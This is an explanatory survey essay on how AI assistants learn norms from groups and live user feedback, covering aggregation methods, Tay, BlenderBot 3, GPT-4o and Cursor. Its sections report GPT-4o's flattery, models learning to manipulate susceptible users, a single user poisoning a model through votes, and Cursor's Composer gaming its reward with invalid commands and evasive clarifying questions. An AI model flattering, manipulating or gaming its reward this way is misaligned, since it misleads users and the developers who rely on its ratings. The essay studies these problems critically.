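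Both approaches suit private conversations, where the assistant can treat people differently. They help less in a shared channel. After learning that 60% want the summary in the channel and 40% don't, the assistant still has to choose one place to post it for the whole group.

### Giving each view its share

One solution is to take turns. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a policy that chooses options at random, roughly in proportion to how many people like each one best. The difficulty is that pooled comparisons don't record anyone's first choice. But they do limit how common a first choice can be. Only 40% of members prefer the thread to the channel, so the thread can be the first choice of at most 40%. The policy finds the lowest such limit for each option and divides it by the sum of the limits:

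P(option) = lowest share that prefers it to any alternative / sum of these shares

For the summaries, the limits are 0.6 for the channel, 0.4 for the thread and 0 for no summary, so the assistant posts in the channel 60% of the time and in the thread 40%. This matches the members' first choices exactly. With more options, the limits may be loose and the match only rough. Kim and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the exact shares from comparisons.

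The rule also limits what people can gain by misreporting. In this example, neither side can raise the probability of its favourite above its true share. But the rule doesn't correct for frequent users. If the minority answers three times as often, the thread gets two thirds of the summaries.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a standard reward model led to a policy that recommended a single film. People preferred that film to a random one 78% of the time, but those with a different favourite never had it recommended. With the proportional rule, the figure fell to 60%, but each film was recommended at least 49% as often as its share of first choices would justify. In a test with a language model and ten colours, the proportional rule gave the worst-served group only 9% of its share, compared with practically nothing under standard training.

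Kim and colleagues also proved that no rule can both guarantee every view some share and always choose the option that beats each of the others by majority. Their method has a setting that moves it gradually from the first aim towards the second.

Proportional shares make sense for films but less sense for norms, because people need to know what to expect. If 10% of a team thinks that anyone may share a colleague's draft, an assistant that gave this view proportional weight would leak one draft in ten. Social Contract AI had a similar difficulty in mixed groups, where its runs split between selfish and altruistic principles.

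### Voting, and voting again when values change

Developers can also hold an explicit vote. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) starts with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for an option. The assistant draws two balls, asks a randomly chosen member which option is better, and replaces the losing ball with one in the winner's colour. Under some technical assumptions, an option that beats every other by majority comes to dominate the urn. Because members are chosen at random, frequent users get no extra say as long as everyone who is asked answers. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the urn's mix of colours keeps cycling, and only its average over time settles down. Heymann replaces the urn with a neural network so that the result can vary with what the assistant knows about a user, but tested this only on synthetic data.

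Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a more elaborate process in which the voters are models of people:

1. From a large set of comparisons, the system learns a few basic reward functions that capture the main ways people's preferences differ. Each person becomes a short list of weights that shows how much each function matters to them.
2. When the assistant has to answer, it generates several candidates. A jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
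3. Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The system keeps the basic functions, calculates weights for the new people, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, each with invented weights for six moral concerns such as care, authority and purity. After 20 comparisons per person, the personal models ordered 86% to 91% of pairs of answers correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, using four voting rules.

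When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually chose the same answer. With a mixed jury, they agreed on only one of the three questions. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, the two rules that give most weight to first choices picked the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and a rule based on majority comparisons picked the 20th-century jury's. So the voting rule matters most when a group is divided, which is also when members are most likely to dispute it. Freedman prefers eliminating the weakest answer in rounds, because language models tend to write several nearly identical answers that could otherwise split the vote.

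Freedman suggests keeping the jury current by including only people recruited within a recent window. If values move by at most δ per period and the window covers ω periods, the jury lags behind the population by at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With a δ of 0.02 a month, this limit is 0.11 for a 12-month window and 0.02 for a three-month window. The longer window makes the jury more representative because it has four times as many jurors, but at the rate Freedman expects for six basic functions, this reduces the sampling error by only about a quarter. The total error also includes mistakes in estimating each juror's weights.

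This adapts faster than DESMON's average over all past complaints. But the system can only detect changes that its basic functions can express. If members start to care about something that hardly mattered when the system learned those functions, such as whether a summary names the people who disagreed, new weights can't represent it. The simulation avoided this problem by using the same six concerns for all three centuries. The limit on the lag doesn't cover such changes either, because it describes people only by their weights on the existing functions.

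### Adding up preferences or agreeing on norms

All these methods combine individuals' preferences into a decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an assistant serving many people should instead follow norms that people with different values could agree on.

The best argument for adding up preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Assume that each member and the assistant choose whatever has the highest expected value for them, and that they all have the same beliefs about what will happen. Assume also that if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the assistant. Then the assistant must maximise a weighted sum of the members' values:

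U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

An assistant that combines members' values by a rule other than adding them can choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Suppose two members need a meeting time. Nine o'clock is worth 12 to the first and nothing to the second, five o'clock is the reverse, and noon is worth 5 to each. A coin toss between nine and five is worth 6 to each on average, so both prefer it to noon. An assistant that multiplied the two members' values for each time would score noon at 25 and both nine and five at 0. The coin toss would therefore average 0, and the assistant would choose noon. An assistant that added the values would score the coin toss at 12 and noon at 10.

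The assistant could multiply the average values instead, which gives the coin toss a score of 36. But then it prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which an agent that maximises expected value never does. Supporters of adding the values see this as incoherent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people or AI systems have to maximise expected value, so they needn't accept the theorem's premise.

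They also doubt that anyone can compare one person's 12 with another's 5. Comparisons between options can't supply these numbers, as the Pell Grant example shows. Somebody has to set the scale, and a member who loses because of it can reasonably ask why it was set that way.

Another objection is that people's answers depend on the kind of question they are asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. Those answers show what users would enjoy, but not whether the model should do it, and they leave out the writers' claim to a veto. Similarly, most of a team might like to see a colleague's unfinished poster, while nearly all of them agree that an assistant shouldn't post drafts without asking. An assistant that only added up what people would like to see would post the poster and break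 that norm.

The best argument for agreement is that the assistant can justify a norm to each person it affects, including those who would have preferred something else. For example, a rule that long summaries go in a thread gives the majority its summaries and keeps the channel quiet for the minority. Agreement may also be more practical, because people can negotiate a few rules without deciding how much every outcome matters to each person, and an assistant has less to learn if it only needs to follow those rules.

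Votes and comparisons are still useful in this approach as evidence of which norms people accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters in preference tuning often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is closer to applying a standard than to stating a personal preference. But a majority can apply a standard badly. If most raters don't notice a demeaning stereotype, averaging their judgements teaches the model that the stereotype is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect.

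People may never agree, whereas a sum or a vote always produces a decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the assistant could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This avoids endless negotiation, but it gives a lot of power to whoever predicts what people would accept. They also suggest that people use separate assistants when their choices hardly affect one another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and favours many sources of authority over a single system that tries to represent everyone. In a workplace, each channel could set its own rules for the assistant. That would settle many disputes about summaries, but it wouldn't help colleagues who disagree and have to share a channel.

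## Products that learned from their live users

Companies have tried to improve chatbots and coding tools with their users' reactions, which are plentiful, cost little, and come from the people the product is meant for. But unlike the members of a team, who know one another and have to live with what their assistant learns from them, the users of a public product are mostly strangers, and a few may enjoy spoiling it for the rest.

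### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with strangers on Twitter. Tay was meant to learn more about language as it chatted with more people (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Two days after the release, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised for Tay's offensive tweets. He said "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability within Tay's first 24 hours (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*).

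Lee didn't say how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay then added the phrases to its vocabulary. But a chatbot can repeat a phrase without learning anything. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and went on to produce offensive posts of its own. Those posts could have come from a changed model, stored user phrases, or just the conversation Tay was having at the time. Lee's explanation doesn't establish that the public taught Tay to be racist in a day, though that popular story may be true.

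Microsoft promised on Tay's website that chatting with the bot would make the experience "more personalized for you". Regardless of how Tay learned, it posted its replies in public, so anything one user got it to write became a problem for everyone. Microsoft had prepared with stress tests, filters and user studies, and its XiaoIce chatbot already had 40 million users in China, but the company still didn't know what a hostile group on Twitter would try.

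### BlenderBot 3

Meta expected such users when it put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for American adults in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could give any message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down they chose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta planned to retrain the chatbot in large batches, instead of having it learn from each answer immediately, so that nobody could change its behaviour overnight.

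Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Only 31% of users ever gave feedback, and about 4% of the chatbot's messages received any. To find out what the feedback was worth, the researchers had paid crowdworkers judge a sample of the messages, with three workers per message and a majority vote:

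| User's reaction | Messages | Share the crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Messages that got a thumbs-down were more likely to be bad, but the crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of them. The users may still have had good reasons for disliking those messages. For example, a user who has just explained that she is a vegetarian may reject a chicken recipe that a crowdworker might find sensible.

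Xu and colleagues call a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. About a quarter of the conversations met it. Users in these conversations were often abusive, but most of their feedback seems to have been genuine. Crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the messages these users liked, compared with 91.7% in ordinary conversations.

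### Filtering out trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, therefore looked at the ratings themselves. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Split the ratings into several parts, and train a classifier on all but one of them.
2. Use the classifier to predict the ratings in the part it hasn't seen, and repeat this for every part.
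3. Remove all the ratings of any user who disagrees with the predictions too often.

They tested it on a small artificial dataset of 200 messages, each labelled safe or unsafe. Simulated users supplied about ten messages each. With only honest users, a classifier trained on the labels misclassified 4% of new messages. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing suspicious users lowered it to 23%, and also removing suspicious labels from the remaining users lowered it to 12%. A classifier trained after removing exactly the trolls' data would still have misclassified 8%, because it had less data to learn from.

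The filters failed against "gaslight trolls", who posted only offensive messages, written to be hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe. Training without a filter gave an error rate of 21%, while five of the six filters gave rates between 28% and 38%. When the filter was applied to each label separately, it mostly discarded honest labels, since only 29% of those it removed came from trolls. The filter that removed whole users did worst, even though everything it removed came from trolls.

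Removing suspicious users from BlenderBot 3's real feedback made little difference to reward models trained on it. A model trained on users' unfiltered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings predicted crowdworkers' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy, and one trained on the filtered ratings reached 82.0%. A model trained on the crowdworkers' own judgements reached 88.8%, using about 23,000 judgements compared with 94,000 thumbs ratings. However, the test favours the crowdworkers' data because it counts their verdicts as correct.

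Like cultural consensus theory, this kind of filter can treat a minority's honest answers as errors. Suppose most users consider swearing unacceptable, a small group doesn't mind it, and 40% of messages contain swearing. A member of the small group who rates every message honestly will disagree with the classifier 40% of the time. A filter that removes anyone who disagrees more than 30% of the time will remove this person along with the trolls, and the remaining data will overstate how much users agree.

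Xu and colleagues used the reward model to label the chatbot's past messages, then trained it to produce more messages like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. People judged the resulting chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, to give good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. In preliminary tests on a smaller version, training the chatbot to imitate its users' messages had made it worse. By the crowdworkers' standards, only 66% of the users' messages were good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's, so an assistant that copied this group would have written worse messages.

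### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's written principles. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

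OpenAI had made several changes at once, including changes to memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It reported no experiment that isolates the ratings' effect, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy they caused.

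Giving a useful signal more weight can change which answer earns the higher reward. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie when thumbs make up a third of the total. Above that weight, the flattering answer wins even though neither signal has become less accurate and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

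OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure, among other things, how often users click thumbs-up, which the model had learned to earn, so this test partly repeated the training signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, which was the only warning. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

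OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes to try new versions on volunteers first. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. That seems defensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the company still has to decide how much the ratings should count.

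### Why approval isn't a norm

Someone who clicks thumbs-up approves of one answer in their own conversation, but may not think ChatGPT should treat other people the same way. For example, a man who asks whether to send a furious resignation letter may enjoy hearing that the letter is brave, though he might want the model to tell his sister to sleep on it if she asked the same question. He can give the flattering answer a thumbs-up even if he believes assistants shouldn't flatter people.

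He also rates the answer too soon. He clicks at eleven in the evening but doesn't learn how good the answer was until the next morning, when he is unlikely to change his rating. A norm against encouraging rash decisions exists largely because people regret them later, and an immediate rating can't reflect that regret.

In a group chat, a colleague might have told the assistant to stop egging the user on. In a private chat nobody else can object, so the developers receive the user's approval but none of the sanctions the answer might have drawn from his family or employer.

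The people who rate are also a self-selected few. Suppose 40 of 100 users love a new, gushing style and 60 find it mildly irritating. If one in ten of the first group bothers to click, and one in fifty of the second, the developers can expect 4 thumbs-up and 1.2 thumbs-down. They'll see an approval rate of 77% for a style that most users dislike. (This is a different problem from the extra weight that frequent users get, and giving each rater the same weight wouldn't solve it.)

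### Users a model can exploit, and users who exploit it

Average results can also hide how a system treats a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

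Ordinary monitoring would probably miss this manipulation. If it raised approval among 2% of users from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, and the developers would take it for a slight improvement. Williams and colleagues also tried further safety training and using another language model to filter out problematic answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

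The experiment shows that a model rewarded for high ratings learns to manipulate users without being told to, if some of them give high ratings for being manipulated. The users were simulated, so it doesn't show how many real people a deployed model would exploit.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers was able to change what a model told other people, once the model had trained on the votes. In their tests, the changes included false facts and insecure code. Tay was attacked by a crowd and the effect was visible within a day, but one person's false fact may go unnoticed until somebody asks about it. A filter that compares users with the majority would also struggle to catch an attacker who votes honestly on everything else.

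### Learning from what users write next

Most people never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but many tell a chatbot what was wrong with its answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the messages, users retried a request and included some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

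They turned these conversations into training data in two ways. In the first, a model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. If someone asks for advice on sleep and then writes "add some numbers", the preferred answer is the one with numbers. In the second, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst for that user. It bases its choice on a "persona", a short summary of what the user seems to like that a language model compiled from earlier conversations.

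Both methods improved a small Llama model. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training, 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training with personas. Ten people also compared the trained models with the untrained one. They preferred the model trained on rewrites in 72.6% of cases and the one trained with personas in 74.0%.

Training on rewrites added about 23 percentage points in the researchers' comparison when a filter removed poor prompts and rewrites, but only 2.5 without the filter. Users' comments were often harmful, inconsistent with their earlier requests, or out of line with common expectations. Data from 1,268 people also gave better results than the same amount of data from ten people.

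For training, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so a complaint could be about a fault that the new answer didn't have. The filter presumably caught some of these cases.

This method is clearly better than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for learning what individuals want, because replies such as "too long" or "that's not what I asked" show what the model should change. But a persona, like the predictions Serramia and colleagues propose, describes one person's preferences rather than a norm. The AI judge's overall verdict simulates how the user would rate each answer, so flattery that pleased the user could raise the score. Jin and colleagues worked from a fixed dataset and only proposed running the method on a live product.

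### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already runs such a loop. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is:

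0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. An assistant in a group chat could learn when to speak up from a similar rule, although colleagues can't press a key to tell it that now is a bad time.

The training method makes successful actions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely, but the calculation is only correct for the version of the model that took those actions. So after every update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that the share programmers accepted rose by 28%. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

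Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after automatically testing it for regressions. In Cursor's own trials, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

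Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting these examples as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits the model made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less and less.

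Malle and colleagues want an agent to ask when it is unsure, and a programmer who saw one of Composer's questions would have thought the model conscientious. How the reward scores questions determines whether an agent asks too much or too little, and the designers may not discover a mistake in that scoring until the habit has spread.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users who want something done will complain. The argument is convincing for broken commands, which annoy people, but it fails when the cheating pleases them, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

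Cursor's signals are better evidence than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in one respect, because programmers press Tab to get the code, not to express an opinion, and they have had time to reconsider an edit that is still there later. But a programming team also has norms, about comments or tests for example, and the colleagues who enforce them may see the code only after its author has accepted the suggestion. A model that learned from acceptance alone could get better at writing code that its author likes but reviewers send back. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which might learn such norms if the reward included reviewers' reactions.

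### Whether a deployed model should keep learning

Behdin and colleagues defend this kind of continual learning in general. They argue that if an agent could find the best possible policy and the world didn't change, it could stop learning, as a program that has solved checkers can. Most agents can't, because the world is too complex for them and keeps changing. So if an agent still receives a reward signal after its release, the best version of it keeps using that signal. An agent that stops learning will get worse until somebody retrains it, and then get worse again.

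Besides Cursor Tab, Behdin and colleagues cite the ride-sharing company Lyft, which in 2021 let its system for matching drivers and riders learn from live results. Before the full release, Lyft ran live trials that alternated between the old and new systems. It credited the change with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

They also argue that a fixed model becomes unsafe too as its surroundings change, and that companies can make learning safer by monitoring it constantly and keeping a fallback policy ready. This is their answer to the objection that a fixed model is safer because people can test it thoroughly.

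Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies only where a trustworthy reward signal exists. Lyft meets this condition fairly well, because a ride either takes place or doesn't. But they also count click-through rates as reliable feedback, and feedback can be recorded accurately without being a good guide to how a product should behave. ChatGPT presumably recorded its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings correctly, yet the ratings were an unreliable guide to how the model should treat people. To learn norms, a product needs feedback that reliably indicates how it should treat people, and none of these products had it.

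*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by giving every user a separate memory. The agent asks before it acts if a request is ambiguous and its memory doesn't help, and it revises the memory when the user corrects it afterwards. Both steps are necessary. If the agent remembers that Kate likes Coke but she has since switched to Sprite, it won't ask, so it needs her correction. Liang and colleagues prove that, when requests are otherwise unambiguous, an agent that updates after its first error makes at most about one mistake per change of preference. Without corrections, its mistakes grow in proportion to how long it runs.

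If each user's assistant has a separate memory, a troll can spoil only their own. The assistant can still learn to flatter a user who likes flattery. Like the separate copies that Fränken and colleagues rejected, it also can't learn a group's norms. A team that wants a shared assistant has to accept some risk that one member's feedback will change it for the others.

Frequent updates also leave less time to catch a problem before the next release. OpenAI needed about two days of live use to recognise that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. A product that released a new version every five hours could have gone through nine more in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. Smaller updates each do less damage, but testers would find a gradual drift harder to notice than a sudden change of tone. Having an earlier version to fall back on helps only if somebody decides to use it. OpenAI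 had the previous version of GPT-4o ready throughout, but the ratings it was watching before the release favoured the new one.

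## When the assistant changes the norms it is learning

A community's view of vandalism can change without any influence from the classifier that learns from its edits. An assistant that talks with people every day may cause some of the change in their norms, and it then learns from behaviour it helped to produce. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this situation mathematically, giving every person a personal assistant that influences them and is influenced by them.

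### Users and assistants that follow each other

Three quantities describe each user. V is the set of values the user holds now, M is the assistant's estimate of V, and E, which the paper calls the normative environment, is the set of values that would serve the user best in present circumstances. In the simulations each is a list of 60 numbers, but a single number, such as how formal the user thinks messages should be, is enough to follow the argument.

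At every step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards what the user values now:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

λ is the assistant's learning rate. M is therefore a moving average of the user's past values, in which recent values count for more. The user's values change for four reasons:

new V = V + exploration + s(neighbours' average − V) + w(E − V) + α(M − V)

Exploration is a small random change. Social influence has strength s, and experience corrects the user with strength w. The last term is the assistant's influence, which pulls the user towards M with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant that keeps closely to its picture of them. "Pull" is a plainer name, and they concede that theirs isn't the usual meaning of "alignment".

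Because M is an average of past values, the assistant pulls users towards their past behaviour. Someone who used to write formal messages gets formal drafts, which are easy to send unchanged.

These values aren't quite norms, because nobody in the model expects anything of anyone else. The closest thing to a sanction is that users whose values are further from E get less out of life with others, which the paper calls lower utility.

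### How far the user falls behind

Leave out exploration and neighbours, and suppose that E moves by v at every step. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each at a fixed distance behind. The assistant's estimate moves by λ(V − M) per step, and this must equal v, so:

V − M = v/λ

The user moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M), which must also equal v. Replacing V − M with v/λ gives:

E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

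This agrees with the paper's own derivation, which writes the same factor as (α + λ)/(λw). With v = 0.01, w = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the distances are:

| | No pull (α = 0) | Pull of α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant behind user | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| User behind environment | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Assistant behind environment | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The pull triples the user's lag but leaves the distance between user and assistant unchanged. If the assistant checked how well it predicts its user, it would find the same error in both columns, so the check wouldn't reveal that it was holding the user back. The user wouldn't notice either. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches them better, so they keep relying on one that is as out of date as they are. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and sycophancy makes it harder to escape.

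Faster learning reduces the user's lag, from 0.3 to 0.14 if λ rises to 0.5 and α stays at 0.2. But a fast learner also reacts to passing moods, and the researchers warn that rapid adjustment could make the system oscillate.

So far E has moved independently of the users. Since a group's norms depend partly on what its members already do, another version of the model lets the users' average values pull E towards them, with strength κ. The environment then moves at only a fraction of the speed it would have had without this pull:

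fraction = 1 / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

With κ = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the fraction is 67% without the assistant's influence and 40% with α = 0.2. The assistants hold back their users, who in turn hold back the norms, an effect Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation.

### Lock-in after a sudden change

Value lock-in means people stay attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances. To study it, the researchers simulated 1,000 users with assistants, moved E suddenly by 0.8, and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After a larger shock of 1.5, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α = 0.5 were still far from recovery when the simulation ended 120 steps later.

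The paper describes the slower users as trapped, which is too strong for this model. Its appendix proves that the effects of any single shock eventually die away, whatever the strength of the pull. With the default settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05) and no further change, about 6% of the gap remains in the model after 120 steps when α = 0.1, and about 37% when α = 0.5. The slower users would eventually catch up unless circumstances kept changing before they did.

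### Groups within the group

Now suppose that E is constant over time but differs between two groups, at +1 for one and −1 for the other. Social influence draws the groups together, and they settle at ±w/(w + 2s). With the default strengths, both 0.05, each group settles a third of the way from 0 to the value that would suit it. The paper calls this normative mode collapse. Personal assistants don't contribute to it, because when nothing changes, each assistant catches up with its user and stops pulling.

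Assistants do contribute if they have something in common. Suppose developers also pull every assistant's estimate towards one fixed set of values, here 0. If α, λ and the strength of this pull are all 0.1, the two groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never meet.

The paper's equations are easy to adapt to an assistant shared by a whole team, though the paper doesn't model one. If M is the average of everyone's values, two groups of equal size give M = 0, and the assistant permanently pulls both towards the middle. With α = 0.1, w = 0.05 and no social influence, the groups settle at ±1/3, so the shared assistant brings them as close together as the default social influence did.

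Who talks to whom also affects whether groups stay distinct. They stayed distinct in a simulation where users regularly reconnected to the ten people whose values were closest to theirs.

### An assistant that loosens its pull

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which α falls while the user is far from E and returns to normal once the user has caught up. In their simulation of a sudden shock, this freed users who were held back by a constant α of 0.8. But if only α changed, M stayed near the old values and pulled users back when α returned to normal. Raising λ while lowering α prevented this.

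But the assistant would have to know E. If it knew which values suited the new circumstances, it would hardly need to learn them from its users. The researchers acknowledge that a real system would need a substitute signal. The distance between user and assistant is the obvious candidate, but a strong pull keeps that distance small by slowing the user down.

### What a model without human data can establish

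In the model, if assistants pull people towards a slowly changing estimate of themselves, people adapt more slowly, and checking the assistant's accuracy won't reveal the slowdown. Both conclusions follow from the model's assumptions and don't require data. But the model can't show whether real assistants pull people in this direction, or how strongly, and the values of α in the simulations are not measurements.

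It also assumes that people ought to move to E. Tomašev and colleagues point out that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to old values could protect people in those cases.

Experiments show that chatbots can shift people's moral views. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas, then discuss them a week later with a randomly assigned chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. People moved towards their chatbot's principle, and much of the difference remained two weeks later.

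Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, added conversations on neutral subjects as a control. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgements, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and when it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes lasted two weeks, and ratings in the control condition hardly moved. But the chatbot always argued against the participant's first rating, and extreme ratings tend to become more moderate the second time anyway. This tendency would show less clearly in the control condition, where ratings initially averaged about 5.5. The researchers report further analyses that rule out this explanation.

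In both experiments, the researchers chose the direction of the pull, so neither tests a pull towards a person's own past. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) comes closer, describing assistants whose accumulated picture of a user overrides the user's current request, which is roughly like acting on an outdated M.

### AI agents in groups that agree on a description

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups in which people and AI agents influenced one another. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In each round, members were paired at random, and each wrote one sentence about the same abstract figure, a tangram made of seven flat pieces. They then saw their partner's sentence and a similarity score, which determined their pay. People knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

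Consensus strength is the average similarity of the group's final descriptions:

| AI agents | People | Consensus strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

A few agents seemed to help the group agree, while a larger minority hindered agreement. The group with 18 agents agreed again, but it described the figure by listing triangles and squares, whereas the group with three agents described it as a creature, such as a sitting rabbit. In groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial descriptions than the agents moved towards theirs. People in the group with 18 agents were also less likely than those in the group with three to say they agreed with the final description.

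The score of 0.725 is a poor guide to what the six people thought, because 153 of the 276 pairs it averages over consist of two agents and only 15 consist of two people. The agents all ran on the same language model and described the figure similarly before the game began.

The number of participants implies that each row of the table represents only one group. Another 24 people without agents might have reached 0.6 or 0.8, so the rise, fall and recovery could partly reflect who happened to be in each group. Consensus also varied with the language model the agents used. When Chen and colleagues gave the eight agents a smaller model, consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725, apparently because these agents kept changing their wording and had less influence.

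A shared description is a convention rather than a norm, because nobody thinks seeing a rabbit is wrong. But the experiment shows that a group can converge on something its human members don't particularly endorse, as with the colleagues who keep sending congratulatory emoji.

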